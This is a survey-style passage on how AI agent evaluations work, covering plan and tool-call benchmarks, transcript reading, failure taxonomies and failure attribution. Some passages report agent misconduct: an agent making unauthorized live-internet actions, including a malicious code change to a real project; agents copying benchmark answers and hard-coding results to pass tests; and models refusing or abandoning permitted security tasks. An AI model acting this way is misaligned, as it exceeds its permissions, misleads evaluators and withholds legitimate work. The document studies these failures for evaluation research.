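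A PDDL validator can check a plan separately from its execution, but only if someone has described the task in PDDL, a formal planning language. For tasks described in ordinary language, testers can ask the agent for its whole plan before it acts. They can also keep the earlier steps of a run the same and test only the agent's next decision.

### Whole plans and next decisions

In a whole-plan test, the model receives a request $Q$ and a set of tools $T$, and writes out all its actions in advance. No tool runs, so a timeout can't affect the score. In a stepwise test, the model receives a recorded run $\tau_{1:j}$, which includes everything the tools returned up to step $j$, and chooses the next $k$ actions:

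$$(Q,T)\to(a_1,\dots,a_m), \qquad (T,\tau_{1:j})\to(a_{j+1},\dots,a_{j+k}).$$

For example, the recorded run might stop just after the database returns "basic economy". The right next action is to tell the customer that the flight can't be changed. Every model starts from the same situation, and a mistake at one point can't affect the tests at later points.

A model that has to write its whole plan in advance can't adjust it to what the tools return, although a sensible agent would often look up the ticket before deciding what to do. A stepwise test usually has the model continue a good run, so it doesn't show how the model copes with its own earlier mistakes.

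### The Agent Planning Benchmark

*Agent Planning Benchmark* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, June 2026) used both formats to test 12 models. The benchmark has 4,209 cases in 22 categories, some of which include images or video.

| Setting | Cases | What the model has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Whole plan | 1,109 | Write every step and tool call, with reasons, before acting |
| Stepwise | 900 | Continue a partial run by one, two or three actions |
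| Extra tools | 1,500 | Do either of the above with 2 to 10 similar but irrelevant tools added |
| Broken tool | 300 | Choose the next action after an important tool returns an error |
| Unsolvable | 400 | Recognize that the task can't be done, and refuse |

The cases come from existing benchmarks, including GAIA, and from real use of an online agent platform. Claude Sonnet 4.5 enriched the requests, added tools and simulated longer runs. Programs, language models and people then checked the results.

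An LLM judge with access to a reference run decides whether each plan is correct and grades it from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.2. It also records six kinds of error. The table illustrates each one with the flight example and gives the percentage of cases with that error. One case can contain several errors.

| Error | Flight example | GPT-5, whole plan | GPT-5, stepwise | GPT-4o, whole plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
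| Misunderstood goal | Cancels the flight instead of changing it | 0.3 | 3.9 | 1.7 |
| Incomplete work | Changes only one of two passengers | 2.9 | 0.8 | 33.5 |
| Broken constraint | Skips the required confirmation | 16.4 | 5.9 | 43.7 |
| Faulty logic | Updates the reservation before searching for flights | 6.3 | 16.3 | 36.4 |
| Misused tool | Expects the search tool to book a seat | 2.3 | 8.2 | 15.2 |
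| Invented fact | Relies on a 9:00 flight that no search returned | 3.8 | 0.0 | 9.3 |

A pass rate would not show that most failures in GPT-5's whole plans came from breaking a constraint, while most failures in its stepwise decisions came from faulty logic.

The next table gives the main results as percentages. The last two columns show how often a model switched to a suitable substitute for a broken tool and how often it refused a task that lacked essential information.

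| Model | Whole plan correct | Stepwise correct | Used the substitute | Refused, information missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 74.5 | 77.4 | 76.3 | 40 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71.3 | 80.1 | 78.0 | 43 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 64.1 | 77.3 | 76.7 | 19 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 55.0 | 69.2 | 74.7 | 65 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 36.5 | 66.6 | 44.3 | 56 |
| Qwen3VL-32B | 22.5 | 59.9 | 68.7 | 31 |
| Qwen3VL-235B | 21.8 | 60.2 | 77.7 | 11 |
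| GPT-4o | 19.5 | 57.6 | 42.3 | 39 |
| InternVL3.5-241B | 18.1 | 59.2 | 74.7 | 39 |
| InternVL3.5-38B | 16.2 | 49.7 | 57.0 | 6 |
| Qwen3VL-30B | 10.7 | 49.6 | 55.7 | 10 |
| InternVL3.5-30B | 8.4 | 38.8 | 37.7 | 35 |

Every model did worse on whole plans than in the stepwise setting, but the gap was 3 points for GPT-5 and 38 points for Qwen3VL-235B. The two settings contain different cases, so Sun and colleagues also compared them on 300 matched ones and again found whole plans harder. Within the stepwise setting, every model became less accurate as the number of actions it had to predict rose from one to two to three.

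Adding irrelevant tools lowered whole-plan scores most for the models that were best at whole plans. On the tasks used for this comparison, GPT-5 fell from 77.3% to 55.4% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 79.3% to 67.0%. The open-weight models changed by at most 3.3 points, but they produced few correct plans even without the irrelevant tools. Stepwise scores changed by between −6.7 and +3.7 points.

When a tool broke, Gemini 2.5 Flash called it again in 24% of cases. The benchmark treats switching to a substitute tool as the best response, although retrying can be reasonable after a brief timeout.

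Models refused contradictory requests in 60% to 80% of cases, but their refusal rates varied much more when something they needed was missing. When the testers removed a necessary tool, GPT-5 refused 75% of the time, Claude Sonnet 4.5 16% and Qwen3VL-30B 2%. When they removed visual evidence, GPT-5 refused 89% of the time and Gemini 3 Pro 16%.

All 12 models are from 2025 or earlier, so the scores are out of date as a ranking. Claude Sonnet 4.5 helped write the cases, which may have affected its own results.

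### Grading a single tool call

A narrower test checks only whether the model makes the right tool call. T-Eval, an early benchmark of this kind, split tool use into separate skills and scored each one. *TinyLLM* (2025) lists these skills as instruction following, planning, reasoning, retrieval, understanding and review. A model that chooses tools well but misreads their results would score high on one skill and low on another.

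The best-known test of tool calls is *The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)* (Patil, Mao and colleagues, 2025). For a single request, its grader parses the model's call into a syntax tree, which separates the function's name from its arguments, and compares the parts with an accepted answer. According to *Behavior Knowledge Merge in Reinforced Agentic Models* (2026), this allows for differences in formatting and argument order but is strict about types. Suppose the expected call is

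`change_flight(reservation="K7Q2", bags=2)`

A model can put `bags` before `reservation` and still pass. It fails if it writes `bags="two"`, because the tool needs a number.

BFCL also includes requests that none of the available functions can satisfy, for which the model should make no call. Hu and colleagues describe another benchmark, When2Call, in which the model has to decide whether to call a tool, ask the user a question or do neither. If a customer writes "Move me to Wednesday" without giving a reservation number, the agent should ask for it. If the customer wants a restaurant table and the agent has only airline tools, it should explain that it can't help. The Agent Planning Benchmark expects a refusal whenever information is missing, even though an agent in a conversation could often get it by asking.

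BFCL has since added longer tasks. In its multi-turn conversations, the grader checks the state of the system after each turn, according to the documentation for EvalScope, a tool for running benchmarks. Version 4 of BFCL adds web search and memory, which together make up 40% of the overall score. Multi-turn conversations make up 30%, and single calls and irrelevant requests make up the remaining 30%.

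### When another route is valid

Comparing an agent's call with a stored answer works when only one call is right. Over several steps, this method can fail an agent for taking a different but valid route. Suppose a customer gives a reservation number, and the reservation record contains everything the agent needs. If the reference path opens the customer's profile first, an agent that goes straight to the reservation can be marked wrong.

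| Position | Reference path | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Open the customer's profile | Open the reservation |
| 2 | Open the reservation | Search Wednesday's flights |
| 3 | Search Wednesday's flights | Update the reservation |
| 4 | Update the reservation | |

A grader that compares the paths position by position finds no matches and gives the agent 0 out of 4, even though the customer is on the right flight. A grader that ignored gaps would give it 3 out of 4, still penalizing the agent for skipping a lookup it didn't need. The judge in the Agent Planning Benchmark avoids this penalty by accepting any route that is feasible and satisfies the task's constraints.

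Another solution is to score the agent by the share of milestones it reaches. Here the milestones could be that the agent has seen the ticket type before the update, that the customer has agreed to the change, and that the reservation ends up on the Wednesday flight. This agent reaches all three and gets full marks. An agent that stops after the customer agrees gets two thirds, which shows how far it got but not whether the errand succeeded. Milestones work best when they describe what must be known or true, because one that names an action, such as "opened the customer's profile", would bring back the original problem.

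Few benchmarks grade anything before the end of a run. Oh and colleagues, in their survey of uncertainty in agents, classified 44 benchmarks and found that only four had labels for every turn. Milestone grading was about a third as common as grading once at the end. Labeling every step takes a lot of work because a run can exceed 100 steps, and a person may need hours to learn the rules of the task. A step may also have several good actions, so a model that seems undecided between two of them isn't necessarily confused.

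### Everyday planning and its answer keys

Travel and scheduling tasks test planning without a formal language. TravelPlanner, from 2024, asks an agent for an itinerary that satisfies several constraints at once, such as a budget and the traveler's preferences. Natural Plan, from Google, gives the model the relevant facts in the prompt and has three kinds of task. La Malfa and colleagues, whose planning system appeared in the previous section, tested models on 50 problems of each kind in three runs:

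| Task | What the model has to find | GPT-5.4 | Gemini-3-flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar scheduling | A time when everyone is free | 82.9% | 93.0% |
| Meeting planning | A route that reaches friends when they are available | 85.3% | 84.4% |
| Trip planning | An order of cities with the right stays and direct flights | 5.3% | 98.4% |

The 93-point gap probably overstates how much worse GPT-5.4 is at planning trips. La Malfa and colleagues inspected the tasks and found that the reference answers count a travel day toward both cities. If someone flies from Rome to Paris on day 3, for example, that day counts toward both, but GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini counted it only toward Rome. GPT-5.4 may well have done the same. If so, its score mostly reflects a different way of counting days.

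Some calendar tasks have the opposite problem. Several meeting times are valid, but the answer key lists only one, so a correct answer can be marked wrong.

As on PlanBench, the LLM judge added more uncertainty. When it compared the same GPT-5.4 plans with the reference answers three times, the scores varied by 12 points on meeting planning, 5.2 on calendar scheduling and 2 on trip planning. Two models a few points apart on meeting planning could therefore swap ranks if the same plans were judged again. La Malfa and colleagues suggest asking for the answer in a fixed format that a program can check. For calendar scheduling, the program could test whether everyone is free at the proposed time. This test would also accept valid times missing from the answer key.

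### Agents that depart from their plan

A good plan helps only if the agent uses it. Many coding harnesses put a standard plan in the system prompt, but the model can ignore it. *From Plan to Action* (Liu, Dehghan and colleagues, 2026) examined how closely agents follow such plans and whether following them helps. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury, 2026) cites the study as covering 10,000 transcripts, but the version published in October covers 21,120.

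Liu and colleagues ran four models in the harness SWE-agent, mainly on 497 problems from SWE-bench Verified. The standard plan tells the agent to find the relevant code, write a test that reproduces the bug, fix the code and validate the fix. The researchers removed this plan, left out a phase, added a phase, changed the order of the phases or repeated the plan every five steps.

They score compliance as

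$$\text{compliance}=\sqrt[3]{\text{coverage}\times\text{order}\times\text{fidelity}}.$$

Coverage is the share of planned phases that appear in the run. Order is the largest number of phases whose first appearances follow the planned sequence, divided by the number of planned phases. Fidelity falls when the agent adds phases that are not in the plan. An agent that reproduces the bug before looking through the code, but otherwise follows the plan, scores 1 for coverage, 3/4 for order and 1 for fidelity, which gives a compliance of about 0.91.

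All four models solved fewer problems without a plan. GPT-5 mini and Devstral-small solved only slightly fewer, because they followed much of the standard procedure anyway. Both did markedly worse with a plan that left out reproducing the bug, and GPT-5 mini also did much worse when the plan left out validation. Liu and colleagues conclude that a poor plan does more harm than no plan. This is probably because the models treated the omission as an instruction to skip that phase. They reproduced the bug more consistently with no plan than with a plan that left out only that phase.

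The conclusion doesn't hold equally for every model. DeepSeek-V3's performance fell only a little when the plan omitted validation, a phase it often skipped anyway. DeepSeek-R1's performance fell a great deal under several altered plans, but mostly because it began to write tool calls in the wrong format. This happened in 349 runs with the plan that omitted reproduction, and in 413 with a plan that only added a summary at the end. These failures are weak evidence about the quality of the plans. The "poor" plans were also sensible plans with a phase missing, so the study doesn't show what a thoroughly wrong plan would do.

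Repeating the plan every five steps raised the success rate of all four models. But only DeepSeek-V3 clearly followed the plan more closely, so the reminders may also have helped by refocusing the agents on the task.

Following the plan isn't always best. Successful runs followed it significantly more closely than failed runs for Devstral-small and DeepSeek-R1, but not for the other two models. GPT-5 mini often skipped reproduction on easy problems and followed the plan more closely on hard ones, so its failed runs were, if anything, more compliant. Each model had between 4 and 16 problems that it solved consistently only without the plan. In the cases that Liu and colleagues inspected, the standard plan had led the agent to write a faulty test, which it then repeatedly tried to pass. Running the project's existing tests also lowers the fidelity score, although Liu and colleagues consider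 this step useful.

An agent may need to change its plan during a run. *What Is Your Agent's GPA?* (2025) describes an LLM judge that checks whether the agent followed its own plan or, if it had to replan, the new one. This is fairer to an agent that adapts, but it brings back the cost and instability of LLM judges.

### How well single decisions predict whole runs

Strong performance on single calls doesn't guarantee success in a longer conversation. LLM Reference's *BFCL* page reproduces results from the official leaderboard of April 12, 2026, including these:

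| Model | Single calls | Several turns |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.6 | 87.6% | 68.0% |
| o3 | 81.9% | 62.3% |
| Qwen3-235B | 90.3% | 44.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 81.9% | 28.1% |

Across the 12 models with a full breakdown on that page, the correlation between these two scores is about 0.45. It falls to about 0.2 without GPT-5-nano, which did far worse than the others on single calls. The remaining models all scored between 81% and 91% on single calls, a narrow range that makes any correlation harder to see. Settings also affect scores. Grok 4.1 Fast scored 70% overall with reasoning and 58% without.

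In the Agent Planning Benchmark, stepwise scores rank the 12 models in almost the same order as whole-plan scores, with a rank correlation of 0.98. These models differ much more in ability, which makes them easier to rank. Even for these models, the stepwise score is a poor guide to how high the whole-plan score will be. For example, Qwen3VL-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash are 6 points apart on stepwise decisions and 15 points apart on whole plans.

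Multiplying the stepwise score doesn't predict whole-plan accuracy either. If GPT-5 made five independent decisions, each with its stepwise success rate of 77.4%, it would get all five right only 28% of the time, but 74.5% of its whole plans were correct. The stepwise cases may involve harder decisions than a typical step, and many of them ask for two or three actions at once.

An agent can still fail to carry out a correct plan. Sun and colleagues tested how plans affect execution, using three models on 200 tasks from τ²-bench. Each model wrote a plan, Gemini 3 Pro criticized it using the six error categories, and the model revised it. In separate trials, the models attempted the tasks with the revised plan, the original plan, or no plan.

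| Model | Correct plans, before and after | Reward, no plan | Reward, original plan | Reward, revised plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 35.0% → 65.5% | 0.54 | 0.56 | 0.63 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 32.5% → 62.5% | 0.47 | 0.58 | 0.61 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 43.0% → 83.5% | 0.57 | 0.62 | 0.69 |

The share of correct plans rose by 30 to 40 points, but the average reward rose by only 0.03 to 0.07. Results on 200 tasks from another benchmark, ToolSandbox, also improved for all three models, so the benefit is probably real, although part of it may come from the help of a stronger model. The plan scores may overstate the improvement because the critic and the judge used the same criteria. Agents also succeeded on many tasks for which their original plan was judged incorrect, presumably because they could correct course once the tools returned results.

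Signals from individual steps are also weak predictors of failure when testers average them. Oh and colleagues averaged the uncertainty in a model's word choices over each τ²-bench run and used the average to predict failure. The discrimination scores ranged from 0.47 to 0.66, where 0.5 is chance.

Tests of single decisions are therefore most useful for finding specific weaknesses. If a model often picks the wrong tool even when given a history of correct steps, its developer knows to work on tool choice. A high score is weaker evidence about whole runs, where the agent has to continue from the situation its own earlier actions created. Testers could make that evidence stronger by taking some of the recorded histories from the agent's own failed runs.

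## Reading transcripts and sorting failures into kinds

Tests of plans and single decisions can find only the weaknesses their designers thought to look for. Testers read the transcript of an actual run to learn what went wrong in it. Ordinary software often stops with an error message where it fails, but Huo and colleagues point out that an agent can fail silently and deliver a wrong result many steps later.

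A pass rate doesn't distinguish between an agent that refuses to start, one that gives up early, one that misuses a tool and one whose database is down. A different prompt might fix the refusal, and the outage has nothing to do with the agent.

Graders can also miss harmful actions, whether or not the agent passes. During a cybersecurity test in July 2026, an agent submitted a malicious code change to a real open-source project. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, stopped the test and reviewed all 122 runs with automated scans and expert reading. The Institute's technical paper, as quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, lists 19 instances of unauthorized action on the live internet. To the Institute's knowledge, none did real harm. A grader that only checked whether the agent had solved the challenge would have missed all 19.

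### From reading to labels

In *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems*, Dubois, Zorer and colleagues (2026) describe how evaluators at the Institute, METR and elsewhere turn transcripts into data. They begin by reading some transcripts of both passes and failures. Besides a random sample, they suggest picking runs that hit a limit, passes that took suspiciously few steps, and failures on easy tasks by an agent that solved harder ones.

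A small random sample of transcripts can easily miss a behavior. If the behavior occurs in a fraction $f$ of all transcripts, the probability that a sample of $n$ contains no example is $(1-f)^n$. For a behavior that occurs in 5% of transcripts, this probability is 36% with a sample of 20 and 5% with a sample of 60.

While reading, testers label what they see with short notes called codes, such as "asks for a reservation number the customer already gave". They then merge codes that describe the same thing and define each resulting category, with examples of what belongs in it and what doesn't.

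To test the definitions, two or more people label the same transcripts independently. Their raw agreement can be misleading when a category is rare. If each reader marks 10% of the transcripts as refusals at random, they will agree on 82% of them ($0.9^2+0.1^2$). Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}.$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. If the two readers agree on 91% of the transcripts but would agree on 82% by chance, kappa is only 0.5.

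An LLM judge can then label the remaining transcripts, but testers have to compare some of its labels with human ones. They should include transcripts that the judge did not flag, because checking only the flagged ones can't show what it missed. When a behavior is rare, even a judge with low error rates can produce more false flags than correct ones. Suppose 200 of 10,000 transcripts contain the behavior, and the judge flags 95% of these and 2% of the others. It then produces 190 correct flags and 196 false ones.

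Dubois and colleagues demonstrate the procedure on agents whose scores on security tasks were unexpectedly low. In some of the failed transcripts, the agent called a key step too dangerous. A keyword search for "dangerous", "not able" and "sorry" found a few refusals but missed others, because the models refused in many different ways. The researchers therefore had a language model sort whole transcripts into four categories:

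- no refusal
- partial refusal, where the agent objects but then makes real progress
- indirect refusal, where it avoids the task without saying so
- critical refusal, where it never attempts the task.

At first the judge sometimes continued the security task instead of grading it, so the researchers clarified its instructions. On a validation set of 400 samples, 99.0% of its labels were correct. Because of the remaining errors, the researchers widened the definition of indirect refusal to include abandoning a task by claiming it can't be solved.

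This is close to a best case, because refusals are fairly easy to recognize and a single researcher wrote all the labels. The researchers also tested the revised judge on the same validation set that had prompted the revision, which tends to overstate how well a judge would do on new transcripts.

### Refusing and giving up

The UK AI Security Institute's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* shows how much reading transcripts can change the interpretation of a score. Nine models from two unnamed developers attempted each of 71 security tasks ten times, producing 6,390 transcripts. Each task required the agent to find and submit a hidden piece of text called a flag. The newest model from each developer solved 55% of the tasks at least once.

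The Institute's staff read transcripts of failed attempts at ten of the tasks, then used programs to check how common the problems were. They found the worst problem by counting messages. About 30% of the transcripts from a model labeled B4 were roughly 800 messages long, and 95% of the model's messages in them were variants of "I'm sorry, but I can't comply with that". The model usually sent this refusal through the tool for submitting flags, which it called 60,000 times in 710 attempts.

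Another model, B5, refused in 10% of its attempts, and 31% of its transcripts contained a warning that the request violated the developer's usage policy. The UK AI Security Institute's shorter account, *Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations*, gives the 10% refusal rate but leaves out B4's much higher rate.

Several models gave up rather than refusing. The harness prompted models to continue whenever they replied without calling a tool, but some kept explaining why they had to stop. On ten tasks that no model solved, three of the older models declared the task unsolvable, asked for more information or gave the user instructions in 20% to 60% of their messages, while the newest model from each developer almost never did.

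The percentages for giving up are approximate. GPT-4.1 labeled the messages one at a time, which worked better than giving it whole transcripts, but the Institute only spot-checked the labels.

B4's pass rate doesn't show whether it could have solved the tasks it refused, and the Institute did not rerun those tasks with the refusals fixed. Giving up is harder to interpret than refusal. An agent may stop because it can't solve the task, in which case continuing would only have used more tokens.

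### What the Holistic Agent Leaderboard found

The *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* combined scores with transcript reading on a larger scale. It covered 21,730 trials of nine models on nine benchmarks, which cost about $40,000 to run. The same model scored differently in different harnesses. A specialized harness beat a general-purpose one in 9 of 12 comparisons on CORE-Bench Hard, which asks agents to reproduce published research, and in 11 of 12 on a small version of SWE-bench Verified. On a web-browsing test, Claude models did better in one harness and OpenAI models in the other.

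Costs on the same web test varied even more. Running GPT-5 in the SeeAct harness cost $171 and running Claude Sonnet 4 in Browser-Use cost $1,577, though their accuracy differed by two points. The models differ too, so the harness doesn't account for the whole gap. The double counting that Liu later found in the leaderboard's logs probably explains no more than a factor of two of it.

The abstract also reports that higher reasoning effort reduced accuracy in most runs, but the detailed results show only that accuracy fell or stayed the same in 21 of 36 comparisons. Even if all 21 were declines, that is close to the 18 we would expect if reasoning effort made no difference. The result is better evidence that extra reasoning often fails to help than that it usually lowers accuracy.

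The researchers then searched 1,634 transcripts from three of the benchmarks using Docent, a tool based on a language model. In eight cases, agents had found the benchmark's answers online, on the dataset site Hugging Face or in a research paper. Other agents wrote plausible results directly into their programs to pass the tests. In separate airline transcripts, some agents booked flights with the wrong credit card.

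Some of the problems came from the test itself. In roughly 40% of failed trials, the agent met at least one obstacle such as a crashing browser or an unavailable file. The inspection also showed that one harness for the airline tasks contained actual benchmark tasks among its examples, so the researchers had to discard runs they had already paid for.

Agents that corrected a mistake during a run were 1.5 to 4 times as likely to succeed as those that didn't. This doesn't show how much the corrections helped, because mistakes may be easier to correct on easy tasks. On two of the benchmarks, failed tool calls explain very little about why a run failed, because almost every run contained one, including the successful runs.

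The researchers also checked a sample of Docent's flags by hand. This tested whether the flags were right, but not how many shortcuts or obstacles Docent missed, so more than eight agents may have looked up answers.

### MAST and TRAIL

Categories made for one benchmark are hard to compare with those made for another, so researchers have proposed general schemes. *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) introduced the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy (MAST), which has 14 kinds of failure for systems in which several agents share the work. The researchers derived the categories from reading 150 transcripts. In three rounds of five transcripts each, annotators labeled the runs independently, discussed their disagreements and revised the definitions. By the end, their agreement (kappa) was 0.88.

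An LLM judge then labeled more than 1,600 transcripts from seven multi-agent frameworks. Against expert labels, the judge was 94% accurate and had a kappa of 0.77. These figures imply that chance alone would have produced about 74% agreement, probably because most kinds of failure are absent from most transcripts. Kappa is therefore more informative than accuracy here.

In *TRAIL*, Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues (2025) marked every error within a transcript instead of labeling the transcript as a whole. They used 148 transcripts of agents working on GAIA questions and SWE-bench problems. Four annotators with debugging experience recorded each error's location, type and severity, and the evidence for it. They found 841 errors, an average of 5.7 per transcript. With four rounds of checking, each transcript took nearly two hours.

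| Scheme | Group | Kinds of failure |
|---|---|---|
| MAST | System design | Disobeying the task, disobeying a role, repeating steps, losing the conversation history, not knowing when to stop |
| MAST | Between agents | Restarting the conversation, not asking for clarification, drifting off the task, withholding information, ignoring another agent, acting against one's own reasoning |
| MAST | Verification | Stopping too early, missing or incomplete check, incorrect check |
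| TRAIL | Reasoning | Inventing facts, inventing tool results or abilities, retrieving poor information, misreading a tool's output, misunderstanding the problem, choosing the wrong tool, formatting errors, ignoring instructions |
| TRAIL | Planning and coordination | Losing context, wasteful repeated calls, drifting from the goal, poor division of work |
| TRAIL | System execution | Wrong tool description, faulty setup, rate limit, login error, server error, missing resource, exhausted resources, timeout |

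Deshpande and colleagues infer high agreement between annotators because reviewers changed the labels on only about 5% of the steps they checked. However, the reviewers were revising existing labels, which is a weaker test of agreement than labeling the transcripts independently. Only 29% of all steps contained an error, so the changes could have affected almost a fifth of the steps with errors.

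Formatting errors and ignored instructions made up 42% of the errors, partly because the researchers gave the coding agent extra rules, such as a limit on output length, to produce more errors. Many of these errors had little effect on the run. Failures of outside systems were rare, but agents often can't recover from them.

LLM judges did badly at this task. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best of the eight models tested, correctly identified both the kind and the location of an error 18.3% of the time on GAIA transcripts and 5.0% on SWE-bench transcripts. On GAIA, it identified the location correctly 54.6% of the time. The SWE-bench transcripts were too long for the context windows of three other models.

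Those models date from 2025, and newer ones probably do better, but labeling long transcripts still seems hard. In October, *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) tested whether models could label whole transcripts of debates between agents. They sometimes recognized broad categories, but were unreliable on narrower ones that required following the evidence from turn to turn. *Ask Your Advisor* (2026) reports a more encouraging result. An LLM judge chose the same main MAST category as a person for 87.5% of the 40 transcripts that its researchers checked by hand. With so few transcripts, the true rate could plausibly be between 74% and 95%.

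### One failure under both schemes

Suppose an airline divides the flight errand among three agents. A service agent talks to the customer, a booking agent changes the reservation, and a checking agent reviews the change. The customer wants a Wednesday flight and will pay at most $100 extra. The service agent passes on the date but not the price limit. The booking agent runs the same search twice, gets a server error, tries again and books a flight that costs $180 extra. The checking agent sees that the flight is on Wednesday and approves it.

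A reader might label the transcript like this:

| What happened | MAST | TRAIL |
|---|---|---|
| The service agent left out the price limit | Withholding information | Losing context, or poor division of work |
| The booking agent repeated a search | Repeating steps | Wasteful repeated calls |
| The booking system returned a server error | No matching kind | Server error |
| The booking agent exceeded the limit | Disobeying the task | Ignoring instructions |
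| The checking agent looked only at the date | Incomplete check | No matching kind |

A team that used only TRAIL could overlook the checking agent, although a price check would have caught the mistake. With only MAST, the team would have nowhere to record the server error, which did no damage in this run but could matter a great deal in another.

Neither scheme settles whether the booking agent made a mistake by exceeding the limit. The system as a whole violated the customer's instruction, but the booking agent never received it. One reader might label the purchase an error, while another might label only the faulty handover.

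### Disagreement between readers

Such choices lower agreement even among trained readers. *Repair or Resample?* (2026) reduced MAST to four broader categories for a study of debugging. After practicing on examples, three annotators chose the main category for each failed run. Their agreement was 0.62 on a version of kappa for more than two readers, well below the 0.88 that Cemri and colleagues reached. But Cemri and colleagues' annotators had helped refine the definitions, and choosing one main category is hard when several apply.

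LLM judges also disagree on the kind of failure, even when they are given the same answers and definitions (*MAESTRO*, 2026). Some failures don't fit any category well. In *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), agents estimating a probability settled on a midpoint to reach a consensus, a failure that matched no single kind in MAST. An "other" category, which Dubois and colleagues recommend, at least makes such cases visible.

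Differences between systems can also distort a comparison. *Ask Your Advisor* notes that one agent can't ignore another's input if the two never communicate. A system whose agents exchange more messages may show more communication failures simply because it has more opportunities for them.

Models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning, so a transcript may show what an agent did but not why. Readers can still count repeated tool calls, but they will find it harder to tell whether the agent misunderstood an instruction or ignored it.

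### Frequent errors and causes

Even when every reader agrees on a label, it may not identify what needs fixing. Cemri and colleagues acknowledge that similar-looking failures can have different causes. If the booking agent repeats a search, the harness may have dropped the first result from the context, the tool may have returned nothing, or the model may have overlooked the answer. All three cases count as repeating steps, but each needs a different fix.

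The most common error in failed runs may also be common in successful ones. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) applied MAST to both kinds of run. With Gemini 3 Flash, repeated steps appeared in more than half of the runs in each group, so repetition alone probably wasn't what made runs fail. Incorrect checks separated the two groups much better, appearing in 66% of failed runs and 14% of successful ones.

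That gap doesn't show that better checking would have made the failed runs succeed. If an agent approves its final answer and the answer is wrong, the check was incorrect almost by definition, so labeling the check incorrect partly restates that the run failed. The mistake may have come much earlier, and a better check might have exposed it without helping the agent find the right answer. To establish the cause, an investigator has to find which error, if corrected, would have turned the failure into a success.

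## Finding the decisive step from the transcript

Researchers call the search for that error "failure attribution." In a team of agents, it means identifying the step that caused the failure and the agent that took that step. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin et al., 2025) formally defined the task and introduced the first benchmark for it, Who&When, to test whether language models can do it by reading transcripts.

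### Two definitions of the responsible step

Let $\tau$ be a run, with $Z(\tau)=1$ if it fails and 0 if it succeeds. An investigator takes a failed run and replaces the action at step $t$ with a correct one. The earlier steps stay as they were, and the later ones change to follow from the correction. If the resulting run $\tau^{(t)}$ succeeds, step $t$ is a decisive error. Several steps may qualify, so Zhang and colleagues hold the earliest one responsible:

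$$t_{\text{fix}}=\min\{\,t : Z(\tau^{(t)})=0\,\}.$$

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, look for the point of no return instead. Let $\tau_{\le t}$ be the run up to and including step $t$, and let $c$ be any way in which it could continue. The responsible step is the earliest one after which every continuation fails (the sign $\oplus$ joins the two parts of the run):

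$$t_{\text{lost}}=\min\{\,t : Z(\tau_{\le t}\oplus c)=1 \text{ for every } c\,\}.$$

The agent at fault can differ between the two definitions. Suppose a customer with a basic economy ticket asks an airline's team of AI agents to switch them to another flight. The agents should refuse, and none of them can undo an update once it goes through.

| Step | Agent | Action | Can the run still succeed? |
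|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Service | Asks for the reservation number and gets it | Yes |
| 2 | Service | Misreads "basic economy" as "economy" and reports that the ticket allows changes | Yes |
| 3 | Booking | Finds a Wednesday flight and proposes it | Yes |
| 4 | Checking | Approves without opening the reservation, which automatically releases the update | No |
| 5 | Service | Tells the customer that the flight has changed | No |

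Under the correction-based definition, the service agent is responsible for the failure because reading the ticket correctly at step 2 would have led it to refuse. Correcting step 4 would also have saved the run, but step 2 came earlier. Under the point-of-no-return definition, the checking agent is responsible because its check at step 4 was the last chance to catch the mistake. A developer might want to know both, since a better check would also catch other agents' mistakes.

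Both definitions are less exact than they look. Zhang and colleagues write that the steps after a correction are "adjusted accordingly to ensure correctness". If this means that later mistakes disappear too, then correcting even a harmless early mistake leads to success, and the decisive step is just the first mistake in the run. If it means only that the later steps run again, the decisive step is the first mistake whose correction alone leads to success.

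Chen and colleagues add a rule about roles to their formula. If an agent fails to catch a mistake it was responsible for catching, they blame the missed check. If the approval at step 4 had not released the update automatically, the booking agent could still have declined to make it. The decisive step would then be the update under the formula, but still the check under the rule about roles.

Later papers define the decisive step differently. *Who is Introducing the Failure?* (2025) defines it as the point where failure becomes inevitable, and *ReCast* (2026) as the earliest step whose correction makes the run succeed. *From Flat Logs to Causal Graphs* (2026) prompts its judge to find the true origin of the failure, but to break ties in favor of the first point that blocks recovery.

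### Who&When

The benchmark contains 184 failures from 127 multi-agent systems. An algorithm assembled 126 of these systems, each for a single question, and each produced one transcript of at most ten steps. The other 58 transcripts come from Magentic-One, a hand-built team of five agents, and have up to 130 steps. The questions come from GAIA and AssistantBench, another test of general-purpose assistants.

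Three experts labeled the responsible agent and step in each transcript. They spent 30.9, 30.2 and 23.2 hours on this, partly because they sometimes had to visit the websites an agent had used and see whether the missing information was there. Each expert was unsure of 15% to 30% of their own labels. They then discussed these cases until they agreed, and checked one another's work.

Zhang and colleagues tested three ways for a language model to find the labeled step. In the all-at-once method, the model reads the whole transcript and names an agent and a step. In the step-by-step method, it reads the transcript one step at a time and stops at the first step it flags as a mistake. In binary search, it predicts which half of the transcript contains the mistake, then repeats this with the chosen half until one step is left. The table gives GPT-4o's accuracy in percent, averaged over the short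 and long transcripts, when the model is and isn't given the correct answer to the question.

| Method | Correct agent | Exact step |
|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 20.6 | 11.6 |
| All at once | 53.5 | 8.7 |
| Step by step | 32.1 | 14.2 |
| Binary search | 40.5 | 13.6 |

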